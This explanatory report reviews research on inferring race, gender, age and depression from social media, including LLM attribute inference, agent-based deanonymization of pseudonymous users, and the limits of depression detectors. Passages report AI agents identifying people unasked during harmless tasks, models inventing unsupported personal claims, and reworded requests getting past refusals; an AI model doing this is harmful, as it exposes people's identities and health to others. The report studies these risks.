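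The four tools correctly identified race and ethnicity for 47% to 86% of scholars, even though the team counted partly correct answers as correct. The best tool mislabelled fewer than 10% of White, Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean scholars, but between 55% and 80% of those who were Black, Filipino, Middle Eastern or North African, or who described themselves as "other".

More data would not fix many of these errors. Two Chinese names, one masculine and one feminine, can both become "Zhang Wei" in the Latin alphabet. Black and White Americans share many surnames because of slavery. Women may take a surname from another ethnic group when they marry. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) compares the same women under two surnames and attributes much of the lower accuracy for Asian and Hispanic women to married names.

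### Disputes over the categories

Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, note that inferring gender from first names reinforces the idea that everyone is a man or a woman. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that M3 does not support non-binary identities. They suggest reading its output as a point on a scale, but M3 was trained on users who called themselves men or women, so a probability of 50% indicates uncertainty between those two labels, not a non-binary identity. A study of depression that used M3 would classify non-binary users as men or women and could not report a rate for them.

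Ethnic categories vary by country. "African American", for example, does not describe people in Nigeria. In Lockhart and colleagues' survey, 5.9% of the scholars wrote their own description instead of choosing an American category. In Pipal and colleagues' sample, 2,000 voters had chosen "other", American Indian or multiracial, and the tools had no correct category for any of them. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which official American health datasets also misclassified over 80% of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native.

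Lockhart and colleagues argue that a name shows at most how other people are likely to see someone. Names are therefore a poor guide to identity but suitable for studying discrimination, since an editor biased against Chinese authors also has only the name to go by. They also point out that researchers seldom infer sexuality or disability from names, however useful the data would be, and suggest that declining to infer gender or race is sometimes the right choice too.

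### Can the estimates support research on groups?

Defenders of these methods reply that inequality cannot be seen without data on who belongs to which group. Kozlowski and colleagues, in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021), call inferring race from names "imperfect, but often necessary". Santamaría and Mihaljević prefer to ask people directly, but consider this impossible in large historical studies. In health research, for example, *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories* reports that poor ethnicity records in Scotland hid a 68% higher risk from COVID-19 among White Gypsies and Travellers.

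The reply is right about the need, but it assumes that individual errors cancel out in a group comparison. They usually don't. Suppose that 10% of women and 5% of men are depressed, and that a tool labels 82% of each correctly. Its group of "women" then includes some men, who lower the depression rate, and its "men" include some women, who raise it. If the groups are equally large and the errors are unrelated to depression:

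measured gap = true gap × (2 × accuracy − 1)

The gap shrinks from five percentage points to 3.2, and with 90% accuracy it would be four. A researcher who knows the accuracy can reverse the calculation, but only if the errors are unrelated to depression. They may be related, because Lockhart and colleagues found that even among scholars who were not transgender, the gender tool was wrong 60% more often for those with disabilities, a category that included mental health conditions.

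Low coverage can distort results more than wrong labels. If 10% of women and 5% of men are depressed, and software finds a face for 4% of depressed users and 12% of others, a study that includes only users with a detected face would measure depression rates of 3.6% for women and 1.7% for men, even if every gender label were right. Women would still appear to have depression about twice as often as men.

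Pipal and colleagues tested the reply with real data by linking the voters in their dataset to party registration. The share registered as Democrats was 53 percentage points higher among Black voters than among White voters. When the team assigned each voter the most likely race, every tool underestimated this gap by 36% to 65%, giving estimates of 19 to 34 points.

Lockhart and colleagues recommend using probabilities instead of labels when estimating totals for a group. This helps with counting a group's members, but it did not help with comparing groups here, because weighting each voter by the probabilities understated the gap by 58% to 81%. Someone with a 60% chance of being White counts partly towards both groups, whatever their actual race, which makes the groups look more alike.

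A method called BIRDiE did much better, missing the true gap by only 1.2 points. It estimates race and the outcome together. If Black voters register as Democrats far more often than White voters, a registered Democrat with an ambiguous surname is more likely to be Black, and BIRDiE takes this into account.

This is the best evidence that inferred traits can support research on groups, but it may not apply to depression on social media. BIRDiE started from BISG probabilities, which work best with a home address. Wang and colleagues had to estimate where Twitter users lived, and their median error of 7.9 kilometres is far too large to identify a city neighbourhood. BIRDiE also assumes that, among people of the same race in the same area, the outcome is unrelated to the name. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* finds that women whom surname-based methods misclassify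 because of a married name differ politically from other women of their own group, which violates this assumption. An error of 1.2 points is small relative to a gap of 53 points, but it would be about a quarter of a five-point gap in depression.

*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) argues that nobody should take name-based results seriously unless the researchers have also analysed self-reported data from the same setting. This seems reasonable for depression research. Asking even a few hundred of the users for their age, gender and ethnicity would show how often a tool is wrong. If the researchers also gave them a depression questionnaire, they could check whether the tool is wrong more often about people who are depressed.

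## What general-purpose AI models infer about a user without special training

M3 and the word lists estimate only the traits they were built for, using labelled examples of each. Anyone can give a large language model a person's posts and, without supplying labelled examples, ask for the person's age, city and occupation in one request, or ask about a trait that has no classifier. The model learned from its training text which expressions and events are associated with which places, jobs and stages of life, so it can use a clue that appears only once.

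Suppose Ana, the invented user from earlier, writes three posts under a pseudonym:

- "Missed the last Metrolink after parents' evening."
- "My Year 11s sit their first paper on Thursday."
- "Twenty-seven years since my own A-levels!"

Metrolink is the name of both a tram network in Greater Manchester and a railway in southern California. Manchester fits much better because Year 11 and A-levels are part of the English school system. "My Year 11s" suggests that Ana is a teacher. Most English pupils who take A-levels do so at 18, and Ana took hers 27 years ago, which would make her 45, not 21.6 as the word list estimated. The language model's answer too depends on an assumption, that she took her A-levels at the usual age. If she took them at evening classes when she was 30, she is 57.

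### Traits from ordinary posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reports the first comprehensive test of what general-purpose models can infer about users. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labelling whatever they could tell about eight traits. They could search the web and see which forum each comment came from, while the models saw only the comments. The best model, GPT-4, matched 85.5% of the labels with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre particularly used in Melbourne, and GPT-4 names the city. The researchers estimated that using the models cost about a hundredth as much as human labelling.

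These figures measure agreement with human readers, who may have been wrong. They also cover only the traits the readers were fairly sure about, 1,066 of a possible 4,160, or about two of the eight per user. The test therefore doesn't show how often GPT-4 would be wrong about the other six.

Labels from the users themselves are better evidence. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on 208 Reddit users who had displayed their age and sex beside their usernames, after removing comments that stated either directly. The simplest method, which puts a user's whole history into one prompt, scored 92.1% across the two traits, although seven users had written too much for it. The team's own method, which turns the comments into a network of linked facts, scored 84.6%, but it worked for every user and showed which comments each answer was based on. A system of four cooperating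 agents, from *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), finished only 144 of the 208 users. All three methods ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer models may do better. But the marking was generous, because an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age.

Models with web access can infer a user's demographics without anyone collecting the posts for them. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave such models only a Twitter username. They compared the models' answers with what 1,384 survey participants had said about themselves, and described the accuracy as moderate to high. The accuracy for age means little, because one of the four age bands ran from 25 to 64 and probably contained most of the participants.

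### Traits from pictures and advertisements

A vision-language model can reason about a photograph in much the same way, even when nobody is in it. For *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024), Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues collected pictures from Reddit, mostly of rooms and objects. They labelled what they could infer about the person who posted each one, and dropped any label that the person's last 100 comments contradicted. GPT-4V matched 77.6% of the 554 labels. It took five minutes and cost $12, compared with 40 hours and about $1,400 for the human labellers.

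| Trait | From comments (GPT-4) | From pictures (GPT-4V) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 94.5% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 69.2% |
| Place of residence | 86.2% | 87.0% |
| Age | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 77.4% |
| Education | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| Income | 62.5% | 46.3% |

The 87% figure for inferring residence from pictures includes answers that got only the country right. When the label gave a city or state, the model often missed it, and only 58% of its answers were as precise as the label. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) reports that most of 13 newer models were better than non-experts at working out where personal photographs were taken.

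Neither study in the table covers depression. Tömekçe and colleagues left out mental health and race as too sensitive. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, since its 12 traits include health status and personality. The researchers asked 251 volunteers for ten photographs each. Their system took about 3.5 minutes per person, compared with 11.5 for a human analyst, and did better than the analysts on abstract traits such as personality. But the volunteers had picked photographs that hinted at their traits, and the researchers then checked that the hints were there, so an ordinary photo album would presumably reveal less.

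AI models can infer traits from material the user didn't create, such as the advertisements they were shown. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that a Gemini model used these advertisements to choose the right age bracket for 41% of users, about twice the rate from always guessing the most common bracket. Its guesses were off by less than one bracket on average. They are useful for targeting a group of people but are poor evidence about any one person.

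### Wrong answers and stated confidence

Most of these tests cover only traits that a person has already found in the material. In ordinary use, a model will also get questions that cannot be answered from the posts. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave models three facts about a user and asked for personalised content. The rate of unsupported claims ranged from 27% for concrete tasks, such as suggesting a gift, to 59% for imaginative ones, such as describing the user's flat. Imaginative tasks strongly encourage invention, so the lower figure is more relevant here. Models that reported fewer unsupported claims in their own answers made more of them.

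In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to identify which was written by a 17-year-old boy, which by a 28-year-old woman and which by a 45-year-old man. Guessing would match a third of the answers correctly on average.

| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
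| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

The boy had written formally and cautiously, and the weaker models treated this as a sign of maturity. When Lee removed the three options and asked for his age, even the best model was right only a third of the time, and three models were never right. Lee used only three texts and chose them because they run against stereotype, so the error rates are weak evidence about writing in general. But the results do show that a model can be confidently wrong for an understandable reason, and that an answer one model gives with 88% confidence can be less reliable than an answer another gives with 67%.

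Letting a model decline to answer might help. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) let GPT-5 decline as they show it more and more of an X user's profile, from the name to the picture. But as in M3's 32-language test, the race labels come mainly from other people's impressions of fairly clear profiles.

### Linking pseudonymous accounts to real people

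An age range, a city and an occupation are rarely enough to identify someone. Older research found that ZIP code, gender and full date of birth together single out about 87% of Americans, but few people post their full date of birth. A more unusual combination, such as a research topic, a former employer and the year of a move, may fit only one person with a public web page. Finding that person used to take an investigator hours, and that effort was the main protection most pseudonymous users had.

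In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web access to identify each person. The agent named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent identified 25% to 52% of the users in two smaller sets from Reddit.

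The team acknowledges that people who link to their real names are probably easier to find than people who are hiding. Another of its experiments avoids this bias by splitting Reddit users' histories into two parts at least a year apart and having language models match the parts among 10,000 candidates. The models linked about a third of the users, and 99% of their matches were correct. But two halves of one account are more alike than a main account and a secret one. People who write more are also easier to link. In a test on film forums, the method linked 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

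Results on real anonymised material are lower. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched 1,250 interviews about work that the AI company Anthropic had published without names. They found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up to repeated checks. Nobody outside the company could confirm these matches, so they then wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best model set-ups identified 47% to 48% of these people. With web search switched off, three models still identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training.

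Stated confidence was much more useful here than in Lee's test. For six set-ups, keeping only the high-confidence names raised the share that were right from 18–45% to 89–97%. A name can be checked against a web page, unlike an impression of someone's age from their style. But when one DeepSeek model claimed very high confidence, it was right 99% of the time with web search and only 55% without it.

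An agent may also identify someone without being asked. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes linked records to individuals during harmless tasks, and did so more often when asked to.

### What this means for mental health datasets

Depression datasets such as eRisk's consist largely of long, labeled post histories from pseudonymous accounts. Many people write about their health under a pseudonym so that an employer or relative won't find out. Some open a separate "throwaway" account for it, but *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures* (2024) notes that they can still reveal enough to be identified.

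None of these studies tested whether people in a depression dataset could be identified, so the success rate is unknown. It is probably low for someone who wrote one post from a throwaway account, and higher for someone who spent years in a support forum and also discussed their job. At Lermen and colleagues' prices, trying to identify 1,000 users would cost $1,000 to $4,000. If the attempt produced 100 names and 90 were right, 90 people would lose control over who knows about their illness, and ten others would be wrongly given someone else's depression label.

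Researchers differ in how far they guard against this. *MindSET* (2025), a large Reddit dataset on mental health, replaces usernames with random numbers but does not scan the posts for personal information. This protects users against someone looking up their username, but not against a model reading their posts. *Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media* (2025) withholds usernames, raw posts and exact quotations, because a search engine can find a quoted sentence. The study drew on an archive of Reddit going back to 2005, and such archives can keep posts that users have since deleted. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) shares labels and post identifiers but no text. An identifier leads back to the original post while it is online, so this mainly helps people who later delete what they wrote.

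### Do the defences work?

Removing names and other explicit details only partly protects users. When Staab and colleagues ran their dataset of Reddit comments through a commercial tool that deletes places, names, dates and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%. The tool leaves indirect clues in the text. For example, it would remove "Melbourne" but leave "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with the city.

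Wen and Li compared several defences on 143 interviews. The first figure is so high because at least one model had already identified the person in each interview.

| Change | People identified (average of 12 set-ups) |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Names and similar details masked | 62.0% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Most revealing passages removed | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |
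| Model instructed to protect privacy | 21.6% |

Averages understate the risk, since an attacker needs only one model to succeed. After masking, 85.3% of the people were still identified by at least one model. Replacing real details with false ones protects people better than masking, but it could spoil the data for depression research. If a redundancy is changed to a promotion, for example, the post no longer makes sense as a record of the person's mood.

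The privacy instruction did best on average, but it offers little protection against someone who wants the name, because that person can leave the instruction out. Even when a model withheld the name, it had already retrieved it in 37% of cases, and in 58% its answer still described the person in some detail.

Language models can also rewrite text to hide the author's traits. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) have one model guess the traits and then rewrite the text to remove the clues it used. This beat commercial tools at both hiding traits and keeping the text useful. But a user may have to send private writing to an AI company to protect it, so Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a small model that anonymizes text on the user's own device.

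Simply asking for a rewrite is less safe than altering the facts in a more structured way. In *Anonpsy* (2026), which covers psychiatric case histories, raters scored the risk of identifying patients at an average of 2.8 out of 5 for plain rewrites and 1.5 for the structured method. These scores were the raters' impressions, and nobody tried to identify the patients.

Khan and colleagues' results suggest an easier approach, which is to edit a few revealing posts and keep the rest. Their method typically traced a correct answer to about 3% of a user's comments, and removing those comments reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. Editing posts would not change copies that researchers have already downloaded.

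Refusals have been the weakest defence. GPT-4V refused 54.5% of Tömekçe and colleagues' plain requests but only 1.2% of the reworded ones. The models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested with usernames never refused. Even if some models refused reliably, people could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Two open-weight models were among Wen and Li's five best set-ups. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block such use, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching. They suggest that platforms limit bulk downloads of posts, but this would also cut off much of the data that depression researchers rely on.

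## How accuracy changes with new people, platforms, periods and real rates of depression

Two recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into a weighted average, make depression detection look very accurate. *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning* (Phiri, Makowa and colleagues, 2025) pooled 36 studies published from 2013 to 2023 and found an average correlation of 0.63 between the models' predictions and the depression labels. *AI in the Wild* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected 67 studies from January 2022 to March 2025 and reported an average of 0.80 for those published up to 2024.

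When a study reported only an AUC, or only sensitivity and specificity, both teams converted the result into a correlation. If a test set has equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed users and each group's scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.63 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.87, and 0.80 to about 0.97. Separating two distinct groups is usually easier than ranking everyone by severity, so a converted 0.63 is less impressive than a correlation of 0.63 with questionnaire scores.

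### What the pooled figures average

Both averages are biased towards good results. Phiri and colleagues had to leave out 90 studies that did not report enough to calculate a correlation, and where a study compared several algorithms, they used the best one. Tang and colleagues followed the same procedure for their 0.80. When ten models are compared on one test set, the best score is partly due to luck. Phiri and colleagues also calculated that over 99.9% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any new study.

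The table breaks the averages down. The AUCs use the conversion above and are approximate.

| Studies | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2023, all 36 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Labels from questionnaires or diagnostic criteria (16) | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Labels from users' statements, or not explained (20) | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Public platforms, such as Twitter (28) | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Private platforms, such as Facebook (5) | 0.37 | 0.71 |
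| 2022–2024, best model from each study | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Yes or no for a post | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Yes or no for a user | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Severity for a user | 0.25 | – |

Studies that based their labels on a questionnaire or diagnostic criteria reported much lower accuracy than the rest, as expected if proxy labels are partly circular. Labels may also explain the gap between public and private platforms. Researchers usually need consent to read private posts and can hand out a questionnaire at the same time, so studies of private platforms probably had better labels.

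In Tang and colleagues' collection, 76.5% of the labels came from human annotation, 10.3% from questionnaires, 7.4% from clinicians or medical records, and 5.9% from users' own disclosures. Tang and colleagues report that models did significantly worse with clinical or questionnaire labels, but the statistic they give (t = −0.12, p < 0.001) cannot be right, because a t value so close to zero would mean almost no difference. Phiri and colleagues' comparison is better evidence.

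Accuracy also falls sharply as the task gets closer to what a clinician would want to know. A correlation of 0.25 for a user's severity explains only about 6% of the variance. All three of Tang and colleagues' averages for particular tasks are below their overall 0.80. That would be very unlikely if they came from the same results, so the task averages presumably include weaker models as well as the best one from each study. Since 79% of the studies judged single posts, the 0.80 mostly measures how well models agree with annotators about posts.

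Tang and colleagues found that models published in 2024 had correlations 0.16 higher on average than those from 2022 and 2023, even after adjusting for the type of task. Deep learning (neural networks with many layers) added about five percentage points of accuracy over older methods. But the advantage of recent work shrank when the team included studies from early 2025, and yes-or-no judgements of posts had improved most. Software has become better at analysing posts, but these results are weak evidence that it has improved as much at recognising depression.

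Phiri and colleagues also conclude that demographic traits predict depression better than language does, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.55. The demographic figure comes from only three studies, and its margin of error easily includes 0.55.

### Weak points in how studies test their models

Cao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media*, looked for reasons published results might not hold elsewhere. They assessed 47 studies with PROBAST, a standard checklist for bias in prediction models. About 64% of the studies used Twitter, over 90% used posts in English, and about 80% selected users or posts by convenience or keyword instead of at random. None had a representative sample of social media users.

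Eight of the studies (17%) did not adequately separate their training and test data or did not explain how they separated them. Only 13 studies tuned settings, such as how fast a model learns, for every model they compared. A team that tunes only its own model gives that model an unfair advantage.

Negation was another common problem. In 27 studies, the researchers did not account for words such as "not" or use a model that can interpret them in context, so "not happy" could count as a sign of happiness.

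Overlap between training and test data makes a model look more accurate than it is, while untuned settings and misread negations probably make it look less accurate. Because these flaws bias results in different directions, the checklist can't be used to correct a model's reported accuracy, and researchers have to test models on people from outside the original dataset. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025), which looks back on early models for predicting depression, includes their clinical and real-world validity among the questions they raised.

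### Moving a model to another platform

A model trained on one platform learns how depressed and non-depressed people differ on that platform. Reddit users often write several paragraphs about their lives, while a tweet may consist of "tired again" and a link. If a model trained on Reddit relies on long passages of self-examination, it will find few on Twitter, even if the users are equally depressed.

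Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained models to detect depression on several platforms and found that they were substantially less accurate when tested on a different platform. They also found confounding factors, which are differences between the depressed and comparison groups unrelated to depression. These can lead researchers to overestimate how well a model works. But datasets from two platforms usually also differ in how researchers chose the depressed users, when they collected the posts and whom they used for comparison. A drop in accuracy between them therefore can't be attributed to the platform alone.

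The usual size of the loss in accuracy is unclear. Tang and colleagues report an average fall of 42.5 percentage points in correlation and 4.5 points in F1, from only five studies. Of the three works they cite for these figures, one describes a method for identifying biological cell types, and another dates from 2018, four years before the period the review covers. It is also odd for correlation to fall so far while F1 barely changes, unless the two figures come from different studies. The 42.5-point figure is therefore not safe to use.

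In *Cross-Domain Depression Detection via Harvesting Social Media* (2018), Shen, Jia and colleagues had many labelled Twitter users but few on the Chinese platform Weibo. They found that the patterns associated with depression differed between the two platforms, and tried to use the Twitter data to improve detection on Weibo.

The predictions of Guntuku and colleagues' language model had a correlation with questionnaire scores of 0.32 on Facebook but only 0.12 on Twitter, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy could be lost on a different platform. The questionnaires also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the platform's effect.

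New users may also write less than the people in a study. Kelley and colleagues divided their data into quarters by the number of tweets. In the quarter with the most tweets, the model explained 4.3% of the variance in depression scores. In each of the two quarters with the fewest tweets, its predictions were worse than giving everyone the average score. Accuracy measured on prolific users is therefore a poor guide to accuracy for people who post occasionally.

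Researchers have suggested several ways to make models transfer better. In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, Nguyen, Yates and colleagues made models base their decisions, to varying degrees, on the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9, and tested them across three social media datasets. The idea is sensible because trouble sleeping is a symptom of depression on any platform, unlike enthusiasm for a particular singer, which a model might otherwise treat as a sign of depression. But a model restricted to symptoms still depends on people writing about them.

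Harrigian and Dredze recommend choosing comparison users by propensity score matching. Researchers estimate each user's probability of being in the depressed group from characteristics such as age and posting frequency, then pair each depressed user with a comparison user who has a similar probability. This removes only the differences that the researchers have measured.

### Moving a model to a later period

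The language that distinguishes depressed users can also change over time. Before 2020, for example, a user who often wrote "isolation" might have been lonely. The word became common during the pandemic, so a model trained earlier could have counted it as a sign of depression in many people who were only discussing the news.

In *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, Aguirre and Dredze found that topics tied to a particular time were associated with errors by depression models. Labels also go out of date, because many users who announced a diagnosis show no sign of depression in their tweets a few years later. If a model no longer flags one of these users, it might have missed an illness or correctly recognised a recovery, and researchers would need the user to complete a new questionnaire to find out which. Harrigian and Dredze therefore advise recording the date of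 each diagnosis and any other psychiatric conditions.

Few studies have looked at change over time. Only four of the 67 studies covered by Tang and colleagues tried to predict how a person's symptoms would develop. The rest used a single snapshot, so they cannot show whether a model trained this year would still work next year.

### Black and White users

A model can also be accurate on average but inaccurate for some groups. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) studied 868 Facebook users in the United States, half Black and half White, matched by age and gender. About three-quarters were women. Participants stated their own race, filled in the PHQ-9 and shared their status updates, so the researchers did not need to guess ethnicity with software or identify depression from public statements.

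White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often. Black participants used these words more than White participants overall, but their use of them did not vary with depression. The team also examined 23 topics that expressed negative emotion and were linked to depression in the whole sample. Five of them, including self-criticism, worthlessness and feeling like an outsider, were linked to depression only among White participants.

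The team then trained one model on each group, using similar amounts of text, and tested both models on both groups. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured depression scores.

| Model trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The model trained on White users explained about 15% of the variance among other White users but under 2% among Black users. With 434 people in each group, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Models that used BERT, an early transformer, showed the same pattern.

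Training a model only on Black users did not make it work better for them, so adding Black users to existing datasets may not be enough. A much larger sample of Black users might still help, but the experiment used equal numbers of Black and White users, and that number was enough to produce a useful model for White people.

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they did not measure, such as tone of voice and speed of speech. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that the results may reflect Facebook more than Black people's language. Many people hide their feelings from a large audience, and those who face racism may have more reason to do so. They might write differently in text messages or to a therapist. De Freitas also argues that newer language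 models, trained on far more text than BERT, may interpret Black users' posts more accurately. Both explanations are plausible, but even a better model cannot detect feelings that people leave out of their posts.

The weaker correlation for Black participants might instead result from problems with the questionnaire. In Gupta's news article *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts*, the psychologist Ryan Boyd points to growing evidence that standard depression questionnaires may work less well for some groups, such as Black men. Inaccurate scores would weaken the correlation even if the language model were good. But random error alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.39 for White participants and 0.13 for Black participants. If language reflected true depression equally well in both groups, the share of variation in PHQ-9 scores that reflects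 true depression would have to be about nine times as high for White participants. This calculation does not cover the possibility that the questionnaire favours symptoms that White people tend to report.

Whichever of these explanations is right, a service that offered help to the highest-scoring Facebook users would probably find a larger share of the depressed White users than of the depressed Black users. It might also give Black users higher scores simply because they write "I" more often.

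### Attempts to balance the training data

Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, examined two Twitter datasets whose depressed users had stated a diagnosis. The smaller had 475 depressed users and 475 others. The larger had 1,400 of each and included part of the smaller one. Both overrepresented white users and women, and the training portion of the smaller dataset contained no Hispanic men.

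Neither dataset included users' ethnicity, so the team inferred it from the words in their tweets, using software that was right for 82% of people in earlier tests. The team kept only estimates with at least 95% confidence, which reduced mistakes but left out people whose writing did not clearly match a category. Because there were few Black, Hispanic and Asian users, the team grouped them as "people of colour".

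The table shows F1 for three versions of the larger dataset: the original, one in which the team adjusted the mix of groups to match a national survey of depression, and one with equal numbers from each group.

| Users | Original data | Matched to survey | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
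| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

With the original data, the model did far worse for men of colour than for any other group. Balancing the groups reduced the F1 gap between men of colour and White men from 0.38 to 0.20, but mainly by making the model worse for White men. Matching the data to the survey helped men of colour more, raising their F1 by 0.11, though accuracy still fell for every other group.

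The pattern reversed in the smaller dataset, where the model did worst for women of colour, with an F1 of 0.41, compared with 0.76 for men of colour. The small number of people of colour probably explains much of this reversal, because a real difference in how men and women express depression would be unlikely to change direction between two overlapping datasets. F1 depends partly on what share of each group is depressed, so the team also compared error rates directly and found differences between groups in both datasets.

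Two of Aguirre and colleagues' findings agree with those of Rai and colleagues. Their model still made more errors for people of colour when it was trained on equal numbers from each group. In the smaller dataset, depressed people of colour used first-person pronouns (here including "we") no more than others did, and the same was true of men of colour in the larger dataset. But adding more data from other groups improved the results for people of colour, which suggests that the groups share some signs of depression.

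### Other languages

The connection between "I" and depression may also depend on grammar. In *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2023) found that first-person singular pronouns contributed little to their model of Weibo users. Chinese speakers can leave out the subject of a sentence, as in "can't sleep again", and the team notes that depressed Weibo users often do. Chinese speakers also sometimes use "I" to express closeness to the person they are addressing. The correlation in this study was 0.33, the lowest in Tang and colleagues' collection.

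Korean speakers often omit pronouns. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* reports no significant link between using "I" and the severity of depression in Korean. The study is only indirect evidence about social media posts, because it analysed the speech of people who already had bipolar disorder. Studying this group may also have weakened the link.

These results qualify the findings of an earlier meta-analysis by Edwards and Holtzman. According to the review *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, it found a weak link between "I" and depression that was equally present across ages and genders, in speech and writing, and in public and private. The review does not mention comparisons by race or language. A sign of depression can therefore be well replicated among the people researchers usually study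 and still fail for others. A model that relies on "I" would need new tests, and possibly new features, before anyone used it in Chinese or Korean.

### False alarms at realistic rates of depression

Even if a model kept its accuracy with new people, most of its flags could be wrong, because depression is less common in the population than in most test sets. Suppose a platform applied Kelley and colleagues' questionnaire-based model to 10,000 users, 800 of whom were depressed. This rate of 8% is close to an American estimate, cited by Aguirre and colleagues, that 8.1% of adults have major depression at any given time. The model's sensitivity was 52% and its specificity 63%, so the results would be:

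| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 416 | 3,404 | 3,820 |
| Not flagged | 384 | 5,796 | 6,180 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Only 416 of the 3,820 flagged users would be depressed, a positive predictive value of 11%. The rate would be 8% among users picked at random and 6% among those the model did not flag. The flag therefore adds very little to what the platform already knew, and the model would still miss almost half of the depressed users.

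The calculation is easier to generalise with odds, which here are the number of depressed users divided by the number of others:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

In the example, the odds of depression before flagging are 800 / 9,200 = 0.087. Multiplying by 0.52 / 0.37, or 1.4, gives odds of 0.122, which is a probability of 11%. For half of the flagged users to be depressed, the multiplier would have to be 11.5. A model that found 70% of depressed users could reach this only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 6% of the others.

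Making the model flag fewer users would not solve the problem. Another model in the same study had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 79%. It would raise only 1,932 false alarms among the 10,000 users, but would find just 264 of the 800 who were depressed. Its positive predictive value would be 12%.

Kelley and colleagues' keyword-based model identifies users who have written a word beginning "depress", whether or not they are depressed. It has a sensitivity of 76.9% and a specificity of 88.9%. If 8% of 10,000 users had written such a word, the model would produce 615 true and 1,021 false alerts, a positive predictive value of 38%. A company that quoted these figures as if they measured depression would make its flags seem more than three times as reliable as the questionnaire test suggests.

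The next table shows how positive predictive value changes with the rate of depression. It includes the PHQ-9, for which Kroenke and colleagues found 88% sensitivity and 88% specificity, and the best system from the 2025 eRisk contest, which detected 94% of the users labelled as depressed and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the others.

| Share of users who are depressed | 2% | 8% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
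| Questionnaire-based Twitter model | 3% | 11% | 26% | 58% |
| PHQ-9 | 13% | 39% | 65% | 88% |
| Best eRisk system, 2025 | 35% | 69% | 87% | 96% |

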